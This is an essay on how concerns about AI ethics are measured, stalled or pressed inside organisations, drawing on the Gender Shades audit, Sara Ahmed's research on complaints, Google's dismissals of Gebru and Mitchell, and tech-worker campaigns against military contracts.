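Gender Shades, the best argument for numbers, began with one person's complaint about her own experience. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini started the project in 2016 for her master's thesis at MIT after struggling with face detection systems herself. She then worked with Timnit Gebru, who was at Microsoft Research at the time.

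In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru put together a more balanced collection of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type.

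The facial recognition systems had error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* puts the rates for darker-skinned women at close to 35% for IBM, 34.5% for the Chinese system Face++ and 20.8% for Microsoft, Gebru's employer.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran the test again in August 2018, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM's accuracy for them rose from 65.3% to 83.5%, according to Biometric Update's *new facial biometric bias study from buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, so it still got about one in six wrong. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse on the same faces than the three companies it had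 covered. This suggests that public embarrassment helped, although with so few companies we can't rule out that the first three would have improved anyway.

The audit's figures established what Buolamwini's experience alone could not. One person's trouble with a camera might come from bad lighting or a faulty laptop. The audit ruled out such explanations and showed that the worst errors fell on darker-skinned women, rather than on women or darker-skinned people in general. It also exposed a weakness in other accuracy figures. One face recognition system had scored 97.35% on a well-known set of celebrity photographs, but by one estimate more than three-quarters of those faces were male and more than four-fifths were white. A researcher whose own face cameras had always detected could easily have been satisfied with that score. The audit is close to what Haraway recommends, since Buolamwini's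 position helped her see what to measure, and the measurements let everyone else check her findings.

The audit was less helpful to people who objected to the technology itself. Buolamwini and Gebru note that American police face recognition networks included at least 117 million people, and they call for monitoring both the use and the accuracy of these systems. A company can answer an error rate by improving its software, but this does nothing for someone who does not want the police to scan her face, and may leave her worse off if the software now recognises her. The audit also had to use the companies' categories of male and female, which Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge leave out transgender identities.

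These error rates are out of date and don't show how accurate current systems are, but the audit's influence has lasted. Witnesses have cited it to the US Congress, other researchers have cited it thousands of times, and reporting a model's errors separately for different groups is now a familiar idea. But the audit took a thesis project, a new collection of photographs and a dermatologist, and the researchers could test the products without asking the teams that made them. An employee who notices a problem two weeks before a launch has none of this, so a manager who acts only on evidence of that quality will rarely have to act on concerns like hers.

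### What a metric requirement lets through

No company can investigate every concern thoroughly, and requiring a metric is one way to choose among them. Suppose employees raise 100 concerns in a year, of which 20 are well founded. In ten of those 20, the harm could be measured, perhaps as a higher error rate for one group. The other ten are hard to measure, such as an objection to tracking people without their consent. If the company looks only at concerns that come with a number, it might have fewer to investigate but miss those ten.

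| Illustrative concerns | Raised | Passed | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well founded, measurable | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Well founded, not measurable | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Unfounded | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 83 |

Before the rule, 20% of the concerns the company had to consider were well founded. Now nine out of 17 are, or 53%. If the company has time for only 17 investigations, this is a big improvement, because choosing 17 at random would turn up three or four well-founded concerns. Employees with well-founded concerns benefit too, as long as they can measure those concerns.

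But the rule also turns away 11 well-founded concerns, nine of which nobody can measure. The company won't notice, because it never investigates them. Since eight of the nine concerns it confirmed were measurable, it may reasonably conclude that serious problems nearly always show up in the figures, even though only half of the 20 well-founded concerns did.

The benefit also depends on unfounded concerns being hard to support with numbers. People can find a misleading statistic for almost anything. If 30 unfounded concerns got through instead of eight, the well-founded share would drop to 23%, hardly better than having no rule, and the company would still miss the same 11 well-founded concerns.

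As a cheap precaution, the company could investigate ten randomly chosen rejected concerns each year. On the original figures, it would expect one or perhaps two of them to be good. That is a low yield for ten investigations, but in this example the company has no other way to find out how many good concerns its rule rejects.

### Concerns that get through without a number

Organisations act on some concerns that nobody has measured. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking. One interviewee's organisation has a chatbot for people who might be victims. Its designers assumed that "somebody might be using it with an abuser looking over their shoulder", without needing to know what percentage of users this applied to. The chatbot therefore has a quick-exit button, requires no account and resets after two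 hours without activity.

An investigator who works with dark-web intelligence described responsibility as "label it, audit it, validate it". His checks for bias and data origin are worthwhile, but as Do-Ngoc and Carmel point out, they reduce ethics to quality control. He can learn from an audit whether his data are reliable, but not whether he should have collected them. He had already settled that question, saying that people who exploit others "have no right to privacy", although his data may well include people who have exploited nobody.

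The difference seems to come from each organisation's purpose. The chatbot exists to protect people who may be in danger, so a risk to them is obviously relevant. Investigators want to find traffickers, so they treat anything that affects their chance of doing so as relevant. Organisations may likewise demand numbers mostly for concerns that do not already fit their purpose. The evidence for this is limited, because Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people said about their own work and did not interview any survivors or workers.

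### Humble technical practices and community-led audits

Widder wants AI ethics to keep using measurement, but with "humble technical practices", in which people who use numbers make clear the limits of that way of knowing. Research papers already list technical flaws, such as a small sample. He wants researchers to also say what they could not learn even from a better sample, and to direct their audience to people who know the problem in another way. He thinks this would be easiest in talks and conversations, and most effective when someone prominent does it.

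Being open about the limits of numbers is ordinary good practice. A researcher in the anti-trafficking study, who handles records of victims, warned that a rise in recorded cases does not mean that more people were exploited, but is "simply a change in how many people were assisted". Buolamwini and Gebru were similarly open about the limits of the categories male and female. Widder makes a less familiar suggestion, that the person with the numbers should then hand over to someone who has none.

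He does not report a trial of this, and it could go wrong in at least two ways. The statement of limits could become a standard paragraph that people copy without reading, as has happened with a lot of ethics paperwork. It could also hurt the people it should help. If an employee with little influence presents an error rate and dwells on what it leaves out, her manager has an easy excuse to ignore it. Widder partly anticipates this by asking people with power to give some up first, but Dotson explains why they seldom want to. A company could learn more by circulating two versions of the same audit, one of which names affected people who are willing to talk, and seeing whether any manager contacts them.

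Widder also recommends audits led by the communities that a technology affects. Peaks Krafft and colleagues have produced a flowchart, a questionnaire and other tools to help people singled out by surveillance technologies examine the systems that public bodies use. They describe their aim as "defiance rather than compliance". Widder presents the toolkit as a model but does not say what happened when anyone used it, so it is unclear from his paper whether officials took the results more seriously than an ordinary complaint.

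Community auditors would face practical difficulties. Anyone with a headset can see the colour of the hands, but outsiders can't inspect a model that a company runs only on its own servers. They may also lack money and expertise. One participant in the anti-trafficking study described small charities emailing spreadsheets of survivors' details without proper safeguards because they did not know how to protect the data. Widder notes that people harmed by AI often get no pay for describing the harm, while academics earn a living collecting their descriptions. A supply-chain monitoring platform in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study does compensate workers for information about their conditions. Its builder treats workers' accounts of their own experience as the more rigorous evidence, calling them "much better hard data" than other people's interpretations.

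### When experiences conflict

Widder does not explain what to do when people's experiences support conflicting conclusions. The chatbot's designers think data that could be traced to a user might lead an abuser to her, while the investigator thinks such data might lead to a victim whom nobody would otherwise find. Both have seen cases that support their view, and one survivor might well want the police to have information that another would be terrified to share.

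Some conflicts disappear if the product can offer a choice. One user may like grey hands and another may want hands that look like hers, and a menu would satisfy both. In other cases the designers have to decide for everyone. Another team in the anti-trafficking study considered adding photographs to a screening tool for workers, to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline practitioners, who had presumably mixed people up before, were in favour. The developers left the photographs out because they decided they carried "too much risk of harm".

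A survey of the workers would have been useful, but counting votes would not have settled whether to include the photographs. If 95 out of 100 workers were happy to have their picture taken and five had a violent employer looking for them, the developers would still have had good reason to leave the photographs out. They would also have needed to ask whether the danger to the five was real and whether the tool could tell workers apart in a safer way. People who speak from experience should have to answer these questions about evidence like anyone else, but a worker should not have to quantify a threat from her employer before the developers will listen to her.

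## How complaints are stalled, and what they cost the people who make them

A complaint can reach people who understand it and still change nothing. Ahmed told Lacey that institutions get rid of complaints by removing the people who make them, by exhausting those people, or by letting the complaint disappear into an administrative system. The steps involved, such as a word of advice or a late reply, often look harmless. Some are, and a complainer can seldom see enough of the organisation to tell which.

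### Warnings and friendly meetings

People often try to stop a complaint before anyone has made it. One lecturer told a master's student to be careful because her professor was "an important man". This was career advice, and it may have been good advice, since someone who has seen complainers lose their references wouldn't help the student by keeping quiet. But a sincere warning stops a complaint as effectively as a cynical one. The professor then keeps his clean record, and the next student gets the same warning.

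AI workers see similar risks. Widder cites research by Michael Madaio and colleagues in which people thought that speaking up for fairness in AI systems could harm their careers, though a checklist could make this easier, presumably because they could say that the question was on the company's own form. In the email that Platformer published, Gebru told her colleagues at Google that life got worse for people who advocated for under-represented groups, and mentioned leaders who did not want to give them good ratings. She wrote in solidarity, but a colleague considering a complaint might have drawn the same lesson as the student.

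A complaint can also stop with the first person who hears it. One woman complained informally about sexual harassment by a senior person in her department, and found out later that her line manager had not passed the complaint on. Ahmed thinks the manager was afraid of becoming a complainer too. The manager may have had another reason, such as believing that the woman wanted to keep the matter informal. Either way, until she found out, the woman had no reason to take her complaint elsewhere.

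In *Strategic Inefficiency*, a post on her blog feministkilljoys, Ahmed quotes two students who went to a meeting about their collective complaint. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the notes were only one or two lines long. One student called it "a kind of cosy chat". As the staff were wrapping up, she said that this was a formal complaint, and the atmosphere changed. From then on, the students said, the university's tone was "horrendous".

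Ahmed thinks the lack of notes helped the university, because a conversation without a record is easy to treat as no complaint. An informal first meeting can be kind, though, since many students would dread one with a minute-taker. The university could have kept the meeting friendly and emailed the students a summary afterwards. The students could then have corrected it, and everyone would have known the date of the complaint.

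AI companies have a further reason to prefer talking to writing. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* points out that ethics staff may spell out risks that would cause legal trouble if they came up in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to show the other its documents. A cautious manager might therefore ask an engineer to raise her worry by phone. If the company then doesn't fix the problem, she will have no proof that she mentioned it.

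### Fourteen months of waiting

One student waited seven months for her university to answer her complaint. She responded, then waited another seven months for a reply. Under the university's own procedures, the whole process should have taken no more than three months. She suspected the university was dragging it out "to try and tire me out so that I will just give up".

Complainers also do a lot of work while they wait. They send reminders, ask who has the file and carry information between offices that do not communicate with each other. One student had to make freedom of information requests and fill in forms to get human resources records, while dealing with "all the emotional damage" around the complaint.

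Delays harm some people far more than others. One international student's visa ran out while she waited for the outcome of her complaint, a process that took six months. She applied for a new visa ten days before the old one expired, but she needed to be in good standing with the university, and her open complaint counted against that. She said that every week the university promised an outcome the next week. She could not work or renew her lease, and she ended up on a friend's couch.

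Her complaint file also went missing. The university blamed staff turnover, because a new officer had taken over her case. She went to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales. It recommended that the university "improve its record keeping", which was sound advice but did not make up for the six months she had lost.

Ahmed concludes that the people who most need to complain are the least able to bear the consequences. An AI engineer whose visa depends on her employer would be in much the same position as this student, even if she earned far more.

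Some evidence disappeared in ways that looked less accidental. One complainer took screenshots of data before somebody removed it by hand, and called the removal sabotage. In another case, the file on a large harassment enquiry vanished along with several others, and the organisation said there had been "a problem in Human Resources". Ahmed points out that losing all the files could hide the deliberate removal of one, but she accepts that nobody can know whether that happened. The missing files are much weaker evidence of deliberate removal than the screenshots, because an ordinary accident would look the same.

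### Inefficiency without a plan

Ahmed calls this kind of delay and disorder strategic inefficiency. She took the term from the words of her interviewees, some of whom believed their universities were slow on purpose. One said that exhausting people was "a very good strategy". But Ahmed uses the term for any inefficiency that benefits an organisation, "whether or not it involves deliberation".

Her clearest example, which does not involve a complaint, comes from her time as a new lecturer. A professor in her department could not be trusted to mark his own courses, and a whole set of exam scripts once turned up behind his chair. Administrators gave his work to other staff, always more junior and usually women, so that students would not suffer. This left him more time for research, which universities value more. He need not have planned this. The arrangement lasted because it suited him and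 because the people who could have ended it had a good reason to keep it.

A slow complaints office could survive in the same way. Suppose it receives 11 complaints a month and has enough staff to deal with 10. The backlog grows by one a month, so after five years 60 complaints are waiting, or six months' work. By then the wait is so long that one person a month gives up. The backlog stops growing, and the university saves the salary of an extra staff member, though no one there decided to wear complainers down.

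Ordinary understaffing is therefore not always a rival explanation, and Ahmed discusses it herself. The university that lost the international student's file had high turnover among the staff who handled student complaints, and those who left took their knowledge with them. Ahmed stresses that many administrators are doing their best, and she worries that blaming human resources can distract from an institution's failure to fund and support it.

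It is harder to show that universities treat complaints worse than other work. A university might be just as slow to pay invoices or repair a projector. A researcher could compare complaints with other paperwork from the same office, or check whether complaints about professors take longer than complaints about junior staff. One good clue comes from Ahmed's interviews, in which a doctoral student with a chronic illness had to complete all the paperwork for her complaint within a week, although she was registered as disabled with the university. Understaffing can explain a university's own delays, but not why it would give a complainer so little time.

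The benefit to the institution is also less certain than Ahmed suggests. Delay leaves an accused person under suspicion for months, and a late, badly documented case is more likely to end up with an adjudicator or a newspaper. At one point she calls slowness "useful and purposeful", which sounds like an accusation of intent, and the word "strategic" encourages people to look for a culprit. The complainer is exhausted either way, but the remedy depends on whether someone is stalling on purpose. The university should discipline an official who is, but if the office is short of staff, discipline will probably make more of them leave.

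### Policies that change nothing

A time limit that nobody keeps is what Ahmed calls a nonperformative, a statement or policy that does not bring about what it names. Philosophers call a statement performative if somebody does something by saying it, as a registrar does by declaring a couple married. Ahmed based her term partly on the work of the philosopher Judith Butler, after seeing British institutions produce many documents about race equality. Ahmed also describes how Kay Inckle, a disability scholar who uses a wheelchair, was given a room accessible only by stairs. An equality officer told Inckle that she "could just go down on her bottom".

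Sociologists call a similar problem decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, and Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a school whose head introduces a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. There can also be a gap between practice and results. Teachers may follow the policy without their pupils learning any more, and the school may avoid finding out.

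On this theory, organisations decouple when outsiders demand something that does not fit their main work. They adopt a policy that satisfies the outsiders and carry on working as before. Ahmed adds that the policy can then serve as proof that the problem is over, as happened with race equality at Lancaster. But a complainer can still use a neglected policy. The academic who pushed her university to investigate on time could do so only because the university had set itself a time limit.

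### Ethics staff without authority

Ali and colleagues looked for decoupling in technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Many people declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them. This suggests that people were nervous, but it makes the sample hard to interpret. Those with the most to fear may have stayed away, and so may those with nothing much to report. (One of the four authors worked at Google Research.)

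The companies published principles and tools for responsible AI. Ethics staff found most of their colleagues agreeable, but lacked support from senior managers. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back her team if an ethical issue got in the way of a launch. A director at a large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

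Ethics staff therefore had to try to change the institution by persuading people one at a time, which is why Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs". One man found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. One woman rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. These methods sometimes worked, but because they depended on personal relationships, a harm might get attention in one team and none in another.

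Requests for evidence could hold up a concern indefinitely. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He did not see anyone find such proof while he was there. Meanwhile, the product stayed as it was, so the company did not have to reject the concern.

Reorganisations also disrupted ethics work. The intern who had three bosses in three months could not find out what earlier teams had tried, so he risked repeating it. Ethics staff lost working relationships they had built up. The reorganisations came from a general enthusiasm for flexibility and do not seem to have been aimed at ethics staff. But a change of manager disrupts a reviewer's working relationships more than it disrupts an engineer's code. Ahmed makes a similar point about universities, where disorder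 that affects everybody can still harm some people much more than others.

The risk of objecting fell on individuals. Companies judged people by how much they contributed to product targets, so time spent on an ethical problem could keep somebody from being promoted. One woman said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. The man who left before he could become a whistleblower had started his company's AI ethics work. He thought it was unfair to make people say that a launch should stop when they were often too junior to stop it.

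Many interviewees thought women and people of colour faced more of this pressure. A Black woman whom the researchers call Ayesha felt she had to speak up whenever she saw something terrible happening. Some of the hostility she met in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads online. She could not simply shut it down, and had to be "diplomatic and graceful" instead.

The interviews are better evidence that people feared reprisal than that they suffered it. Many participants cited Gebru's departure from Google as proof of the danger, so one well-known case had affected how people at other companies judged their own risk. Their fear may have been reasonable, but their references to Gebru are not separate cases of punishment.

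A few participants worked at companies with a more formal process, in which every product had an impact assessment at the start and a "sensitive use" went to a committee for approval. Most of those who described such a process liked it. This is a good argument for procedure, even after Ahmed's stories about the harm procedures can do, because nobody has to get a reputation for demanding a review if a form triggers it.

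### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Atomisation means keeping people who complain apart, so that a shared problem looks like separate individual ones. Viola learned from her union that other people had made complaints like hers, and thought she had been kept apart from them in this way. Ahmed argues that when each case is treated separately, harassment seems to be about one harasser, and nobody has to examine the institution. Widder applies Ahmed's term to Microsoft's decision to break up one of its AI ethics teams.

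Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They helped product teams apply the principles that the company's Office of Responsible AI wrote. A former employee said that people would read the principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned that the team was closing, during layoffs of 10,000 people across Microsoft.

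Meyer (2023) suggested in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft must have asked itself whether it was focusing too much on AI ethics. There is a more specific reason in a recording of a meeting after the October cuts, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that the company's leaders were putting "very very high" pressure on him to get OpenAI's latest models to customers fast. When one employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concerns about harm to society, he said he didn't think he would.

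Montgomery also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into the product teams. Widder quotes part of this as Microsoft's defence of the layoffs, but Montgomery said it five months before they happened, when he was still telling staff that the team would survive. Microsoft later told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice.

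Dispersing the team probably made it harder for its members to compare what they saw in different products. Those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans. But the reviewers in Ali and colleagues' study did best when they joined a project early, which is easier for someone who already works with the product team. Microsoft also still had three groups working on AI risks. A member of a product team who could take a problem to one of them would be much less isolated than Viola was.

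Microsoft did not say in its statement whether the dispersed staff still met or whether any of them could delay a launch. Without those details, the evidence supports a more modest claim than atomisation: Microsoft wanted to release products faster, so it gave up a group that could object together.

Working together had not always been enough. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In tests, prompts that named an artist and a medium produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that the tool could harm artists and Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true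 if Microsoft made a change other than the one the team suggested.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Google stalled Gebru's paper only briefly. By her account, policy and public-relations staff gave her no feedback for two months and only asked for updates. The deadline for retracting it had nothing to do with the conference and fell in a week when almost everyone would be away.

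The paper concerned large language models, an important technology for Google that helps run search engines and digital assistants (Fortune, 2020). This gives Google a possible motive for suppressing criticism, but it does not show that the review was a pretext. Defending the decision to withdraw the paper, Dean objected to the short notice and wrote that someone at Google had approved it for submission without waiting for the reviewers.

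Gebru said that more than thirty researchers had a draft, and Dean complained of short notice. Both can be true, because circulating a draft is not the same as submitting it for formal review. They disagree about whether the review was normal. Dean called it "our regular process", but his email does not mention the confidential document to human resources. When VentureBeat asked Google for comment, a spokesperson replied with a link to Dean's email, so the email was also the company's public answer.

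Both sides also say that she offered to work out a leaving date, but Google did not negotiate one. According to NDTV, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in the research division, told her by email that Google could not meet her demands and respected her decision to leave. Kacholia added that parts of her message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru tweeted that Dean had fired her for that message. DatacenterDynamics quotes Alex Hanna, a member of her team, who found it "incredibly wild" to hear from a vice-president that their boss had resigned when she hadn't. Platformer did not publish the email in which Gebru set her conditions, and its exact wording could matter. But offering to agree on a leaving date is different from resigning on the spot. Google chose the date and cited her conduct, which makes her departure look more like a dismissal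 than Dean's email suggests.

Gebru was complaining about nonperformatives in her message to the mailing list, though she did not use the word. She wanted colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, which she thought were useless because nobody was accountable for the results. She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's new hires that year, while one manager had reached 39% without any incentive to do so. Writing more documents "will tire you out but no one will listen", she wrote, and she suggested focusing on holding leaders accountable instead.

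Dean told staff that Gebru had asked them to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and urged them to continue. Gebru had claimed that the work was not producing results, and Dean acknowledged only frustration with "the pace of progress", though an employer can reasonably object when a manager tells hundreds of colleagues that such work is useless.

Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, in February 2021. Widder puts the language-model paper at the centre of both women's dismissals. It came out that year as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors. The paper may well have started the conflict, but Google said it dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly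 been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Ahmed's interviewee who took screenshots before her evidence disappeared had a similar problem. After seeing Gebru lose access to her account without notice, Mitchell had good reason to worry about losing records. But a technology company also has good reason to forbid employees to copy confidential files, so a complainer who collects proof can give her employer a stronger case for dismissing her than the complaint itself would have.

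On the day it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced the end of an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure but did not publish the findings. It promised a simpler process for publishing research, new procedures for sensitive departures and more staff to work on retaining employees. It also said that senior managers' performance reviews would depend partly on diversity goals, which is close to the accountability that Gebru had asked for. These promises could prove to be nonperformatives too, but managers will find a target in their performance reviews harder to ignore than another document.

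Removing the critics was a poor way to keep criticism of language models quiet, and it hurt Google as well. Platformer reports that several more leaders left the department and that the company lost credibility on responsible AI.

### Costs that leave no record

Gebru was unusually well placed to complain because she was already well known, and journalists published her side within days. Most of the people in these studies suffered less visibly. They lost months of their time or left their jobs before anyone could push them out. Personnel records may not show that someone resigned from exhaustion.

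Fortune (2020) reported that the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces much of American labour law, had accused Google of using "terminations and intimidation" against workplace activism. The accusation alone does not establish that Google did so, and cases that reach an agency cannot show how many employees face reprisals without reporting them.

Reliable figures for AI workers are scarce. The survey in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* counted practitioners who rarely or never gave senior colleagues their views on ethical issues. Some may have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, others because they considered the issues minor or expected someone else to speak. Reprisals are even harder to count, because an employer is unlikely to record a dismissal as a reprisal.

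A company could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who did not. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they do not know who spoke up. The company has most of the records it would need, but if it found a difference, former employees could use the finding as evidence against it.

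## How single complaints become collective action

People who complain alone seldom know who complained before them. One postgraduate student told Ahmed about a woman who had filed a complaint and whom, people said, "no one goes near". The student had gone along with this story until she herself wanted to complain about harassment and bullying, and realised that people might soon say the same about her.

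A complainer who discovers an earlier case therefore learns what they may lose by complaining. Another of Ahmed's interviewees still thought each complaint was worth making, because it gave credibility to the next. This person said an institution can live with one tombstone outside its window, but a whole graveyard is "much harder to manage".

### From a private worry to a public letter

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wanted Google to refuse too. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how he looked for allies.

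Turner posted a message in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He wrote to them privately because he believed that Google frowned on organising through large channels. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who had defended the company's handling of Gebru's paper in 2020. Clicking on a heart is a fairly safe way to show sympathy, so Turner could not tell from the hearts what anyone would risk.

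Employers can make it harder for workers to find each other. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over an earlier military contract, told a Fortune reporter with the same surname that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), an organiser says their company closed its chat system for several weeks after learning of union activity. Layoffs were under way at the time, and the organisers could no longer see who still worked there.

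Once people have found each other, they can pool what they know, which makes it harder for an employer to dismiss a complaint as one person's opinion. Pooling also raises the risk that one careless person exposes everybody. Union organisers often record how far each colleague supports the campaign, which one of them admitted can feel intrusive. The record helps them plan, but an employer who got hold of it would know whom to watch. Some organisers moved to more secure software, but less technical colleagues struggled to use it.

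The group then has to agree on a demand, and a precise one is harder to satisfy in name only but also harder to get hundreds of people to sign. Turner first tried to stop Google's sales to immigration agencies, after federal agents killed two people in January, and turned to the Pentagon deal as it became urgent. He expected that a vague request not to sign a bad contract would produce a bad contract that looked better, so he used vacation days to write 25 pages of contract terms. They included a review body whose advice managers could override only by disclosing it to AI staff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never heard their verdict. In April, more than 600 employees signed a much simpler demand that Google refuse classified military work altogether.

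An employer can answer an internal letter quietly. Once the letter is public, customers and journalists may add pressure, and the employer may ask who broke the rules on speaking to outsiders. A walkout also interrupts work and makes each participant's absence visible. But visibility also attracts support. One organiser in Sum and colleagues' study became more comfortable backing a union after seeing colleagues do so openly.

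### What researchers have counted

In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) classified 150 actions by technology workers, using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action. They drew the actions from the 139 entries up to 2021 tagged "ethics" in an archive built mainly from English-language news, splitting some entries into several actions.

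Letters and petitions accounted for 73 of the 150, just under half, though the researchers call this a majority. There were 13 assemblies, 11 protest strikes and nine new institutions such as unions. No strike involved most of a company's workers.

The archive contains what journalists noticed, and a letter is easier to report than a quiet refusal. In the wider archive of about 500 entries, half of those about white-collar workers had an ethics tag, compared with 9% of those about blue-collar workers. This gap may reflect how entries are tagged rather than how much workers care about ethics, since an archivist may file a warehouse worker's complaint about a dangerous machine under working conditions.

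Boag and colleagues cannot give a success rate, because the archive records single actions and often omits how many people took part. They report that in 2017 and 2018, 1% to 3% of a company's workers could sometimes win by attracting publicity, but that companies then learned they could wait out some bad press. In 2019, for example, hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, asked the company to cancel a contract with the US immigration agency ICE. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but the site had tens of millions of users, and the campaign failed.

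Boag and colleagues adopt the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's rule that the more a concession costs an employer, the more power workers need to win it. In November 2018, more than 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Three months later, Google stopped forcing employees to take disputes to private arbitration. The rule fits both cases, but it is hard to test because people usually judge how much power was needed after they know who won.

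Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces. Three of the four researchers had worked on union campaigns, and they left out some findings that employers could use against unions. At one company, managers started a union campaign by firing a "beloved" colleague who had spoken against their decisions, but elsewhere repeated layoffs frightened people into silence. A start-up's investors withdrew their funding when its union campaign became public, and managers told staff that voting for the union would probably kill the company.

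Most of these campaigns began over pay, job security or discrimination, though many organisers also opposed military and police uses of technology. One data worker believed data they had labelled might have helped train weapons. They said, "I should be allowed to take my data back," a remedy that ordinary grievance procedures do not offer.

### Project Maven and the Pentagon deal of 2026

Project Maven was a $9 million Pentagon contract under which Google built software to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. Executives debated some of the petitioners in front of staff, but this did not calm employees. Nine respected engineers also refused to build an "air gap", which would physically separate government data from other data. Google needed the air gap to compete for secure contracts.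 In June Google said it would not renew Maven, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

According to press reports at the time, other engineers could have built the air gap without much difficulty. The nine engineers who refused probably mattered because of their standing and because managers could not tell how many more would refuse. Many people also saw Maven as a trial run for a $10 billion contract, so Google gave up more than the $9 million Maven contract.

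The 2026 campaign had less support than this. When the letter to Google's CEO came out on Monday 27 April, its signers included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers objected that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from its own, so "trust us" would be the only safeguard, as The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains. Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, and a staff memo said that Google "proudly" worked with the US military.

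Several things may explain why the second campaign failed. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing, while most of Google's competitors had agreed, so refusal looked riskier than in 2018. Employees also had less bargaining power. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites research by Haydn Belfield that attributes AI workers' influence partly to their scarcity, but Laura Nolan and an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that layoffs and automation had weakened technology workers. Turner thought some employees still had influence and others did not. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care a great deal if ten stars did, or just Dean.

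Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that signatures from Google staff added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already abandoned one military contract. The employees may therefore have worried the Pentagon more than they worried their employer, though the deal still went ahead.

OpenAI's staff seem to have got further. After the company agreed to similar terms, some employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Since staff and customers acted at the same time, we can't tell which group prompted his response.

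### Two campaigns with other demands

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop punishing people who raise concerns about risk, to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept public disclosure if internal routes failed. They did not ask any company to drop a product or a customer. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. The reply was friendly but did not commit OpenAI to the signers' principles. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which was some evidence for the letter's argument.

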